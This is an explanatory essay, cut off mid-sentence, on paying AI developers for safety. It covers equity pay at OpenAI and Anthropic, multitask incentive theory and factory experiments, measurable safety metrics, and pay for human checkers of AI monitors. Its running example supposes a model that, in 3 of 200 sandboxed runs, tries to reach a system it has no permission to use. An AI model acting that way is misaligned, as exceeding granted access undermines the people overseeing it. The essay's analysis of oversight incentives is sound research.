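# Paying AI developers for safety outcomes

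## How AI developers are paid, and what safety-linked pay would change

Outcome-linked pay rises or falls with a measured result rather than with time worked. Sales commissions and chief executives' bonuses for hitting profit targets are examples. Safety-linked pay is outcome-linked pay that depends on a safety or security result. A chemical plant uses it when managers lose part of their bonus after a serious spill. An AI company would use it if engineers lost part of theirs after a model they had released helped someone break into a hospital's computers. AI companies already use outcome-linked pay heavily, and almost all of what outsiders know about is paid through company shares. It is much less clear whether linking part of their staff's pay to safety would make them more careful, and when it might backfire.

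Economists describe such arrangements in terms of a principal, who sets the pay, and an agent, whose effort the pay is meant to change. Suppose an AI company is due to release a new model on Monday. In the last week of testing, engineers give the model long computing tasks in a sealed-off environment, and in 3 of 200 runs it tries to reach a system it has no permission to use. The engineers can patch this fault and release on time, or ask for four more weeks to find out whether it is part of a wider problem.

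Here the company is the principal and the team is the agent. The company's leaders might well choose the four weeks if they knew what the engineers know. But the company can base pay only on what its leaders see, which is a launch date, a rival's announcement and a two-page summary of the tests. From those, they will struggle to tell whether a team that found little had searched hard or stopped searching.

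Principal and agent roles also form a chain, in which the board is the principal to the chief executive, the chief executive to the managers, and the managers to the engineers. A scheme that covers only the chief executive's bonus therefore affects the launch team indirectly, through changes in what managers ask for.

### What makes up a developer's pay

Salary is fixed, so an engineer who keeps the job earns the same amount whether the model is released on Monday or a month later. A bonus is an additional payment for a given period, which the company calculates by a formula or leaves to a manager's judgement. If the formula counts launches per quarter, a team that asks for a month's delay loses money when the delay pushes the launch into the next quarter.

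An equity award is pay in shares, share units or options, so its value depends on the company's. A share unit is a promise to hand over a share once certain conditions are met. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. In an example from SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, an employee who can buy at $10 when the share is worth $50 gains $40 per share. If the share never rises above the fixed price, the employee gains nothing from the option.

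These awards become the employee's own only when they vest. Technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months. On that schedule, according to SmartAsset, someone with an award of 20,000 shares who leaves after eleven months may get none of them. After twelve months she has 5,000, and the rest vest over the next three years. An engineer who is thinking of resigning because she is worried about Monday's release would lose her unvested shares if she left.

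Performance reviews, in which a manager periodically judges someone's work, usually affect the bonus, the next equity award and promotion. Promotion can easily matter more than any single bonus because it raises pay in every later year. Reviews can favour launches even without a written formula, because a shipped product is easier to describe on a review form than an accident that never happened.

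### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

Equity awards at OpenAI have averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of data that OpenAI gave its investors, cited by Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Adjusted for inflation, that average is seven times what Google reported in the year before its stock-market listing, and 34 times the typical level at 18 other large technology companies before theirs. OpenAI also paid one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions, after Meta hired away more than 20 of its employees. A few star researchers could be raising the average far above what a typical engineer receives.

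More recent accounts from OpenAI's British subsidiary are consistent with this. According to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, a Swedish report that relies on the Guardian's reading of those accounts, 110 staff shared £87 million in wages in 2025, and the subsidiary recorded a further £168 million in share-based pay. That is about £791,000 in wages and £1.5 million in shares per person. The share figure is an accounting cost and nobody received it as cash, since staff of an unlisted company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Still, about two-thirds of the recorded pay rises and falls with the company's value.

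The conditions on OpenAI's awards are harder to establish because there is no public prospectus. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out going public that year, The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* reports. Jacobs writes that OpenAI dropped its rule that new employees must work six months before any equity vests. That reduces the financial cost of resigning early, whatever the employee's reason for leaving.

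Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had to disclose more. On 26 October 2026 it publicly filed an S-1, the registration statement that a company must lodge with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. It then priced the shares at $83 each on 18 November, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million in 2025, of which salary made up only $654,167; share units and options accounted for about $13.3 million, and much of the rest went on security and a share buyback. His salary has since risen to $1.38 million a year. The Indian business daily Financial Express lists the awards that he and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, each received:

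| Award to each of the two | Size | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options, June 2025 | 992,500 at a fixed price of $2.38 | Continued service, month by month through 2025 |
| Share units, June 2025 | 1,717,000 | Continued service, from February 2026 in quarterly steps; IPO registration takes effect |
| Options, February 2026 | 1,431,490 at a fixed price of $17.66 | Continued service |
| Share units, February 2026 | 2,374,010 | Continued service; IPO registration takes effect |
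| Share units, July 2026 | 537,430 | Continued service; IPO registration takes effect |

The filing apparently calls the registration requirement a performance condition, which could mislead a quick reader. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the condition is only that the registration statement become effective. Once the company has listed, the condition has no further influence on anybody. From then on, an executive has to stay in the job, and the value of the shares depends on the market price. The same article gives the company's stated purpose as retaining its leaders and aligning their incentives with long-term shareholder value. None of the press accounts of these pages mentions a safety measure.

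The value of these awards depends mostly on the share price. The 1,717,000 share units from June 2025 were listed in the pay table at $9.26 million. They were worth about $30.3 million at the end of that year, and the same number of shares would be worth about $142 million at the offer price. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had reported pay of $720,250 for 2025 and received no new award that year. But he joined in 2024 with 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30, and at $83 a share the gain on those is more than $1.1 billion before tax.

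Clawback rules, which let a company recover pay it has already given out, do not link pay to safety either. Financial Express reports a clawback policy that applies after a financial restatement, when a company has to correct its published accounts. On that description, a release that did great harm would not trigger the policy if the accounts were accurate.

Ordinary staff hold similar awards. Most of their share units require four years' service plus the same registration condition, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Their options carry an average fixed price of $2.89, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* puts the paper gain on all outstanding options at $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026. The filing does not show how that gain is split among the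 holders, so an average across the 5,300 staff would be of very little use.

Salaries are also high, though much smaller than the equity. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic offers base pay above $400,000. Salaries in US visa filings range much more widely, from about $134,000 to $1.38 million for a "member of technical staff", the catch-all title for people who build the models. *Які зарплати отримують ІТ-фахівці, які працюють в Anthropic*, on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua, repeats these figures from Business Insider.

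Staff cannot quickly reduce this exposure by selling shares. Mint reports that they may sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day and another 35% after the first results, and that most must then set the number, price and date of any sale well in advance, many of them at least 60 days ahead. An engineer who learns that a model is misbehaving therefore still holds most of her shares if the news gets out soon after. That might make her more careful before a release, but it might also make her less keen for problems to become public.

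Cooley's *Executive Compensation*, a drafting guide from the law firm, explains that the pay section of an S-1 covers executive officers and directors. The company need not disclose there what a manager writes in an engineer's review, or whether a team has a cash bonus that depends on test results.

### Paying for launches, for safety results or for safety work

Companies can tie developers' pay to deployment outcomes, safety outcomes or safety activities. Pay for deployment outcomes rewards release and use. For example, the launch team might get a bonus if the new model has ten million weekly users by the end of the quarter. Equity also rewards deployment, to the extent that investors value launches and revenue. Pay for safety outcomes depends on what the model does, so the same team's bonus might shrink with every confirmed case, in the first six months after release, of the model acting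 outside its permissions. Pay for safety activities rewards completed work, and a scheme described as "paying for safety" may be of this kind. The team might earn its bonus by completing forty planned sessions in which testers try to make the model misbehave, whatever the testers found.

Each bonus would affect Monday's decision differently. The bonus for users rewards release. The bonus for sessions rewards finishing the list, and a team that had finished it by Friday would have no further financial reason to investigate the three odd runs. Only the bonus that depends on later incidents gives the engineers a financial stake in whether those runs were a sign of a wider problem. But it is paid late, and it depends partly on luck and on whether anyone detects the incidents. Activity measures, such as the number of sessions, appeal to companies because the team controls them and anyone can count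 them.

A test score, such as the share of attacks that a model resists before release, is a result of a kind because it describes the model. But a company that bases pay on the score is using a proxy measure, a stand-in for the result it wants, which is that the model behaves safely with real users.

The size of the payment matters as much as its basis. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic earns $400,000, holds 20,000 unvested share units and could earn a safety bonus of 10% of her salary, or $40,000. At $83 a share, her units are worth $1.66 million, so a 2.4% fall in the share price would cost her about as much as the bonus pays. One engineer's decision will seldom move the price that much, so the comparison overstates how strongly the shares influence her. It is more accurate for a senior manager who decides when to release the flagship model and probably holds far more than 20,000 units.

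### What companies attach to AI in executive pay

Among companies in general, the few that mention AI in their pay plans mostly reward executives for using it. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed the disclosures of 2,500 companies for *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (2026) and found that 65 of them, or 2.6%, included AI in executive incentives. Only 14% of those, about nine companies, used an explicit AI metric. Another 57% made AI part of broader goals such as transformation or efficiency, and 29% left it to a judgement of the individual executive. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes an earlier count by the same firm that found 58 companies, so the practice is spreading slowly if at all.

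These plans do include risk, but usually as a secondary goal. Haggerty mentions a financial company whose goals combine AI governance with adoption and deployment milestones, and an executive whose personal goals include setting guidelines for AI use and managing the associated risks. Both examples reward safety activities. By contrast, one industrial company replaced an environmental, social and governance component of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption and use, weighted at roughly 5%. Haggerty warns that such measures can reward the rollout of tools that hardly anyone then uses. A bonus for the number of safety tests run has a similar problem, because the number can rise without the model becoming any less dangerous.

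These figures cover listed companies, and most of the AI goals in them concern firms that deploy AI rather than train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the companies in the count filed their reports. Pearl Meyer suggests that a developer of foundational models might pay its executives for technical progress, platform performance and keeping critical talent. The list omits safety, which seems striking given what such companies say about their own products.

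A search of news coverage from July 2026 onward found no frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models) with a published scheme that ties its developers' pay to safety results. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a laboratory could have announced a scheme earlier or could run one privately. Microsoft is a partial exception among large AI companies, since it ties part of its senior executives' pay to security.

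The laboratories do disclose attempts to weaken the financial incentives of particular people. Altman holds no equity in OpenAI, and when Vanity Fair asked him about a drop in the share price, he answered "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, gets a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, though IBTimes UK notes that they can revoke the pledges. Even if they keep them, a higher share price would mean a larger gift.

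All of that concerns a handful of people at the top. For everyone else, Anthropic relies partly on whom it hires. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic asks candidates about safety trade-offs that could hurt revenue, and some remember the question as being about the stock crashing. One applicant wrote on an anonymous forum that they had said they would not welcome the stock becoming worthless, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Two former employees told Axios that the question was not previously part of the interview. It may well select people who would accept a fall in the value of their stock, but they would still bear that loss, because an engineer who argues for four more weeks of testing holds the same share units as a colleague who wants to release on Monday.

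## How a bonus divides effort between safety and speed

A bonus can change both how hard an engineer works and what she works on. Economists wrote about how hard people work for about twenty years before they gave much attention to what people work on, and their earlier theory is still the easier place to start.

### One task and a noisy measure

Suppose an engineer's only task is to make an AI model resist misuse. She puts in effort e, and the company measures a result x, which is her effort plus luck. It pays her a fixed sum plus b times x, so the bonus rate b is the share she keeps of each extra unit of result. At b = 0 she has a flat salary, and at b = 1 she keeps the full value of anything she adds.

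The theory measures the burden of her effort, in tiredness and lost evenings, as c·e²/2. Each further unit of effort adds more burden than the one before, and at effort e the next unit adds c·e. She stops when the next unit adds as much burden as it earns her, which happens when c·e = b, so her effort is b/c. A higher rate b makes her work harder, and if nothing else mattered, the company would set b at 1.

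But a high rate also exposes her to luck. If the luck in x has variance σ², her pay has variance b²·σ². Someone who dislikes uncertain pay would accept r·b²·σ²/2 less on average to be free of it, where r measures her risk aversion. The company has to make up that amount in the fixed sum, because otherwise she would work elsewhere. The best rate makes the combined gain of both sides, e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2, as large as possible. Putting in e = b/c and solving for b gives:

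b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), derives the same formula. For example, if x is a safety score from 200 test runs and r·c·σ² is 1, the best bonus rate is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the company can afford only 50 runs, the luck in the score has four times the variance, so r·c·σ² rises to 4 and the best rate falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. With c at 1, her effort also falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though she is as able and willing as before, because the company can't measure her effort as accurately.

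Serious accidents with AI models are rare, so a bonus that depended on them would mostly reward luck, and the formula would set the bonus rate close to zero. Baskin's *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* reports similar advice from Holmström himself, who said that high-risk industries do better with fixed salaries, while steadier and more transparent jobs can rely more on performance pay.

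Better information about what the worker did allows a higher rate. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an extra measure is worth including in pay if, and only if, it adds such information. He illustrates this with burglary insurance. If locking the door affects whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, the policyholder should pay a fixed amount per burglary and the insurer should cover the rest. Similarly, if an engineer's care affects whether a breach happens but not how far it spreads, her bonus should shrink by a fixed amount per breach, however large the damage.

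The formula also assumes that pay rises in a straight line with results. Many real bonuses instead pay a lump sum for reaching a target, and a salesperson who has reached this month's target may hold further sales back until next month. Under straight-line pay she gains nothing by waiting, because every sale earns the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider this kind of theory best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where results build up from steady effort. A quarterly launch bonus fits that description much better than a penalty for an accident that may happen three years later.

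### Two tasks that compete for the same week

The main subject of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is a worker with several tasks. In the last week before Monday's release, the engineer can get the AI model ready to ship, or she can investigate the three odd runs from its tests. Call her effort on speed a and her effort on safety s, and let the two together cost her:

(a² + s²)/2 + k·a·s

The number k measures how much the tasks interfere with each other. At k = 0 they are independent, so work on the release makes the safety work no harder. When k is positive, each unit of effort on speed adds k to the cost of the next unit of safety effort. At k = 1 the cost depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other.

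The company pays βa for each unit of speed and βs for each unit of safety. The engineer also cares about safety for its own sake, and m is what a unit of safety effort is worth to her without payment. Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for work without a bonus because a bonus for one task can displace the unpaid work that people do on another. Theories with one task usually assumed that nobody works without a bonus, which does little harm when there is only one task.

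She raises each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings her. For speed, that means βa = a + k·s. For safety, it means βs + m = s + k·a. Solving the two equations together gives:

s = (βs + m − k·βa)/(1 − k²)

a = (βa − k·(βs + m))/(1 − k²)

Speed pay has a minus sign in the line for safety effort, so higher speed pay reduces safety effort. This is effort substitution, in which effort moves from unpaid or lower-paid tasks to better-paid ones. The table shows this effect for k = 0.5 and m = 0.6.

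| Pay for speed (βa) | Pay for safety (βs) | Speed effort | Safety effort | Total effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

When the company raises pay for speed from 0.4 to 1, the engineer's safety effort falls from 0.53 to 0.13, even though she cares about safety as much as before and nobody has told her to test less. Her total effort rises, so a manager who sees her staying late could easily conclude that the bonus is a success. If the company then adds safety pay of 0.4, her safety effort rises to 0.67 and her speed effort drops from 0.93 to 0.67. The launch slips a little, as a company should expect when it wants more safety work from the same people.

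These formulas hold only while she does some of both tasks, which, with no safety pay, requires speed pay between 0.3 and 1.2. Above 1.2 she does no safety work. This cutoff depends on her private concern for safety, m. If m were 0.5 instead of 0.6, her safety effort would reach zero at a speed pay of 1. In the theory, m is fixed, though paying people for safety might change how much they care about it.

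Holmström explains in his lecture that a company can restore effort on a neglected task by paying for it directly or by paying less for the task that competes with it. In the example, safety effort returns to 0.53 if the company cuts speed pay back to 0.4, or if it keeps speed pay at 1 and adds safety pay of 0.3. Adding safety pay preserves much more speed effort, 0.73 compared with 0.13 when speed pay is cut. But it requires a measure of safety, and any luck that affects the measure also affects the engineer's pay.

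Holmström cites BP before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill as an example of a company that pushed measurable results too hard. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but strict compliance with safety rules is harder to monitor, and a short delay in repairing a backup system may look almost harmless. He calls this pressure a likely cause among several, so the spill illustrates the theory but does not test it.

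### Why flat pay or separate jobs can be better

If the company can measure speed perfectly and safety only roughly, what should it pay for each? Suppose a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula then reduces to two short ones:

βs = 1/(1 + r·σ²)

βa = 1 − k·(1 − βs)

Here σ² is the noise in the safety measure. The formula for safety pay is the one-task formula again, with c at 1. The formula for speed pay is more surprising, because it depends on how well the company can measure safety. With k = 0.5 and m = 0.6 as before, the best rates and the effort they produce are:

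| Noise in the safety measure (r·σ²) | Best pay for safety | Best pay for speed | Safety effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| No usable measure | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The best rate of pay for speed falls by half from one row to the next, even though the measurement of speed doesn't change. If a company without a usable safety measure paid the full value of speed, 1, the combined gain to the company and the engineer would be 0.64, compared with 0.81 at a rate of 0.5. So it can be right to pay weakly for a result that the company can measure perfectly. Bonuses for launch dates are a plausible case, since a launch date is about as easy to measure as anything a software company does.

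When a company has no usable measure of safety and a perfect measure of speed, the best rate of pay for speed is the value of speed minus k times the value of safety. If k is 0.5, a unit of safety effort is worth 2 to the company and a unit of speed effort is worth 1, the best rate is 1 − 0.5·2 = 0, so the company does best with no bonus. If safety is worth more than 2, the formula gives a negative rate, which would charge developers for speed and is hard to imagine in an employment contract.

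The engineer in the example would do no work on speed under flat pay, because she has no interest of her own in shipping. Most real engineers like to see their work released. Holmstrom and Milgrom deal with this by assuming that people will happily work up to some limit for a fixed wage and divide those hours as the employer asks.

They apply this to a builder who is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the builder cares only about his total hours, apart from pay, and that a job done without any care is worth nothing to the owner. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to spend all his time on finishing punctually, and the owner gets a worthless job. With a fixed fee, the builder works the hours he is content to work and splits them as the owner wishes. This holds even if the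 builder does not mind risk. Commercial buyers can specify quality standards and check them, which might explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion while contracts for home remodelling seldom do.

The builder corresponds to k = 1, where the engineer puts all her effort into whichever task brings her more per unit. With m = 0.6 and no safety pay, speed pay of 0.59 would not affect her safety work, but 0.61 would end it. Nobody behaves quite like that, but the more directly an engineer's time on speed comes out of her time on safety, the more even a small launch bonus can reduce her safety work.

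Another remedy is to give the tasks to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of job design, two equally able workers share a large number of small tasks. The cheapest arrangement makes one person responsible for each task and groups the hardest tasks to measure into one job and the easiest into the other. The worker with the easily measured job gets strong bonuses and works harder, while the other gets weak bonuses. At an AI company, the engineers who prepare a release might earn a launch bonus while the people who investigate odd test runs receive only a salary, so a delay would not reduce the investigators' pay.

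Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their theory "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". It assumes that a company can group tasks however it likes, but they point out that producing output and maintaining its quality cannot always be separated. This is a serious problem for AI companies, because a separate team can investigate the three odd runs, but the people who write the training code have to take care themselves. Separate jobs therefore help most with testing and least with the everyday decisions that determine what the testers will find.

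A company can also use rules where it cannot use pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder the main work is to measure and reward, the more competing activities an employer should forbid, and they offer this as an explanation for the rigid rules of bureaucracies. A company could, for example, bar any AI model from shipping while a breach of its permissions remains unexplained. It would not need to set a bonus rate, because developers could not ship sooner by leaving the breach unexplained.

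Some patterns in other industries fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. They also note that a fast-food franchisee, who owns the business, keeps at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of an otherwise similar company-owned restaurant typically has no explicit incentive pay. This may be because strong rewards for this year's sales would lead the manager to neglect the longer-term value of the business. Holmstrom and Milgrom already knew these facts when they wrote the paper, so the facts are weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction would be.

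### When safety work also helps the product

Everything so far depends on k being positive, but k is negative when safety work makes the other task easier, as some of it does. Suppose the engineer spends a month building a tool that records every step an AI agent takes. The tool helps her find the step at which the agent ignored its permissions, and also why the agent crashes on long jobs. The effect of a launch bonus then reverses.

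With k = −0.5 and m = 0.6, raising speed pay from 0.4 to 1 increases safety effort from 1.07 to 1.47. If the company has no measure of safety and a unit of each kind of effort is worth 1, the best speed pay is now 1 + 0.5, or 1.5. The company should pay more for speed than speed is worth because speed pay also increases safety effort.

It is easy to conclude too quickly that k is negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that how the tasks interact in the worker's own costs matters for pay, and that an interaction in the value of the finished product does not have the same effect. For example, customers may want a fast model only if it is also safe, but that does not make the engineer's testing quicker.

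The customers' preference can still affect her effort through the measure that determines her bonus. Suppose that measure is sales, and each unit of safety effort adds g times as much to sales as a unit of speed effort. A higher bonus rate then raises her safety effort whenever g is larger than k. If k is 0.5, safety work must add more than half as much to sales as the same amount of speed work. That could be true of a product for hospitals, but it seems less likely for work that prevents faults customers wouldn't notice until something went badly wrong.

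Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a similar choice in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, where competing AI companies each divide their computing power between safety and performance. A number, θ, sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. They write that θ could be low or even negative in markets where only safe systems do well, such as the one for self-driving cars, but they think a substantial conflict between safety and performance is more likely. They also expect a conflict in decisions about how to use a finished system, such as whether a car may drive itself only on highways or also on city streets.

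Their theory covers how companies spend money but not how they pay staff, and nobody appears to have measured k for engineers at an AI company. k may well differ between tasks in the same team. A recording tool that an engineer builds six months before a release probably helps with both tasks. In the final week, any hour spent on the three odd runs is taken from the launch, so k is probably positive just when the release decision is due.

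A company might also be able to make the tasks complementary by design. Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, proposes that the employer audit hard-to-measure work only when the visible results are good. The company would audit engineers' safety work only if they met the launch date, and would pay them more if the audit went well. Engineers working to launch on time would then have a reason to be careful about safety too, because meeting the date would trigger an audit.

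In the worked example, this scheme amounts to an extra payment of h times a·s, since the chance of an audit rises with speed and the reward from it rises with safety. The payment reduces k to k − h. At h = 0.5 it cancels the conflict, and safety effort stays at 0.6 however much the company pays for speed. Sinclair-Desgagné concludes that the company can then use strong bonuses again. The scheme requires an auditor who can tell thorough safety work from a convincing imitation, and a company without one must rely on weak bonuses or rules.

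Engineers may also answer to several people who want different things, such as a product head who wants to launch and a safety board that wants more tests. Sinclair-Desgagné argues in *Incentives in Common Agency* that audits of this kind can also ease that problem, if people's dislike of risk falls quickly enough as they become richer.

### Tests with real workers

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the most direct test of effort substitution, which ran in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers in the study packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the items and did not record who had made them, so workers could expect that nobody would know how careful they were.

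After a period of normal work, half the workers in each session received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The rest received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped, so the researchers could compare each worker's output with and without the bonus. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked every item and recorded each worker's mistakes.

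The bonus was roughly 40% of base pay. Compared with the encouraging letter alone, it raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The letter alone raised output by about 9%. Without the letter-only comparison, the researchers would have attributed a 25.6% increase in output to the bonus.

Almost all the loss in quality occurred among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each item, raised output by only 3.7%, and their defects did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the same difference in the published version of the paper.

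Hong and colleagues think that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit, so a further bonus could change little. The worked example does not predict this, because in it an increase in speed pay reduces safety effort by the same amount whatever the starting rate. To explain the difference, Hong and colleagues also assume that each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, by a growing margin. The factories had also chosen their own pay systems, so some other difference between the two groups might have contributed.

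It is unclear which group AI engineers resemble. They hold shares, as if on a piece rate, but one engineer seldom moves the share price, so in practice she is closer to a worker on a flat wage. A new launch bonus could therefore draw a lot of her effort away from safety. The experiment also covered simple tasks in sessions of about three days, and the workers probably saw the bonus as a one-off. A yearly bonus at an AI company would give managers time to notice a decline in quality, but it would also give staff time to learn which parts of their work nobody checks.

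Other tests have given mixed results, and Hong and colleagues think this is partly because employers in those studies could often see the quality of the work. In an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and it did not fall when workers received a bonus for quantity. Another study paid academics to meet a deadline when reviewing papers for an economics journal. They became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not fall, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

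Colleagues can see only part of an engineer's safety work. They read her code and her test report, which have her name on them, but perhaps only she knows whether she spent Friday afternoon trying to reproduce the three odd runs or reran the test once and moved on. A launch bonus is most likely to reduce the work that others can't see.

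## Which safety outcomes can be measured well enough to pay for

To reward the engineer for spending Friday afternoon on the three odd runs, a company needs a measure that improves when she does the work and not otherwise. The main candidates are serious incidents, near misses, evaluation scores, the time a team takes to fix known faults, milestones and auditors' ratings. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but didn't, such as a test run in which the model tries to reach a forbidden system and the sealed environment stops it. An evaluation score is the model's result on a standard set of tests.

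| Measure | What it captures | How noisy it is | Who controls it | How staff could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incidents | Harm that has happened | Extremely, since most years have none | Luck, and whoever decides what counts | Define incidents narrowly, or avoid looking for them |
| Near misses | Dangers that a safeguard or luck stopped | Less, since they are more common | The staff who report them | Stay silent if low counts pay, report trivia if high counts pay |
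| Evaluation scores | The model's behaviour in tests | Depends on the number of runs | The team that runs the tests | Train on similar questions, or rerun until the model passes |
| Time to fix known faults | Speed of repair after discovery | Moderately, since one hard fault can dominate | The team that logs and closes faults | Leave hard faults unlogged, or close them early |
| Milestones | Completion of planned work | Hardly at all | The team | Choose easy milestones, or tick boxes |
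| Auditors' ratings | An outsider's overall judgement | Depends on the auditor and the access | The auditor, and the company that grants access | Steer what the auditor sees |

Serious incidents are the closest measure of what the company cares about, but they are the hardest to base a bonus on. Milestones are easy to pay for, but a team can reach all of them and still release a dangerous model.

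### Why rare accidents make weak incentives

An AI company might promise a developer a bonus for every year without a serious incident. Suppose the chance of an incident is 2% a year if she is careless and 1% if she is careful, and that being careful costs her $10,000 a year in extra hours and lost opportunities. Being careful raises her chance of getting the bonus from 98% to 99%, which increases her expected payment by 1% of the bonus. The bonus must therefore be at least $1 million to cover the $10,000 cost.

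A careless developer would still collect the $1 million bonus in 98% of years. A careful one would collect it in 99%, so the company would pay her $990,000 a year on average for care that costs her $10,000. That makes the bonus a very expensive way to get the care, even though the care is worth its cost whenever an incident would do more than $1 million of damage.

The company also learns little from clean years about which developers were careful, because a careful developer has a 90% chance of ten clean years in a row and a careless one has an 82% chance.

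The required bonus equals the cost of care divided by the amount by which care lowers the chance of an incident. If care costs $10,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance from 20% to 10%, the bonus must be $100,000. If it cuts the chance from 50% to 25%, the bonus need only be $40,000. The main attraction of using near misses and failed tests is that they happen often enough for care to reduce their chance measurably, so a smaller bonus is enough.

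Basing the bonus on a whole team's record makes the problem worse. In a team of 50 developers who carry the same risk, each might get the bonus only if none of them has an incident. If the other 49 are careful, one developer's care raises the team's chance of a year without an incident from 59.9% to 60.5%. Each developer would need a bonus of about $1.6 million to make that care worthwhile.

A $1 million fine after an incident would give an employee the same reason to be careful at much lower cost to the company, but very few employees could pay it. Cancelling unvested shares is more realistic, although the company then has to wait for incidents to be discovered.

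### Paying people to check a reliable AI

The same arithmetic applies to people whose job is to catch an AI system's mistakes. For example, an AI company might use an AI monitor to label the log of each test run as safe or suspicious, then pay people to check the labels. As the monitor improves, its mistakes become rare, and a checker who approves every label without reading the logs will almost always be right.

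*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models this situation, building on earlier work by Bastani and Cachon. The AI system gives a wrong output with probability p. The checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and corrects a wrong output with probability q(e), so the final output is wrong with probability p·(1 − q(e)). More effort catches more errors, but each further unit of effort catches fewer than the last and costs her at least as much. She knows p and the payment rule, her pay can never be negative, and she chooses the effort that leaves her best off after subtracting its cost.

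Yin and colleagues' first theorem concerns linear pay, such as a fixed sum per correct output, for checkers who don't mind risk. Keeping effort above a given minimum requires an average payment of at least C/p per task, where the constant C depends on that minimum. The required payment therefore grows without limit as p approaches zero, which they call incentive collapse.

Suppose that checking a log carefully costs the checker $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of the monitor's mistakes, while waving it through catches none. Care raises the chance of a correct final label by 0.8·p, so the pay per correct label has to be at least 1/(0.8·p) dollars:

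| Monitor's error rate | Pay needed per correct label |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | $12.50 |
| 1% | $125 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 |

A second theorem covers any rule that bases pay only on which outputs are correct and never pays less for getting more of them right. That includes random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with other checkers. For these rules, Yin and colleagues prove only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p if the checkers don't mind risk. This minimum is much lower, because when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

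The difference between the two theorems matters in practice because a company can spend much less than straight-line pay would require. It could offer a single bonus for a batch of 1,000 logs with no wrong labels. A careless checker with an error rate of 0.1% would have a 37% chance of a perfect batch, while a careful one would have an 82% chance. Checking the whole batch costs the checker $1,000, so a bonus of about $2,200 is enough to make careful checking worthwhile. That comes to $2.20 per log, compared with $1,250 under straight-line pay.

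But if the monitor improves to one mistake in a million labels, almost every batch will be perfect without any checking. The bonus would then have to be about $1.25 million, which is $1,250 per log again. Larger batches would help for a while, but the company has to find out whether every label is right, and a careful checker can still lose the whole bonus by missing one mistake.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant mistakes. For a small share of tasks, ρ, the company replaces the AI system's output with a wrong one and pays a bonus b whenever the checker corrects it. They call these sentinel tasks. The checker raises her effort until

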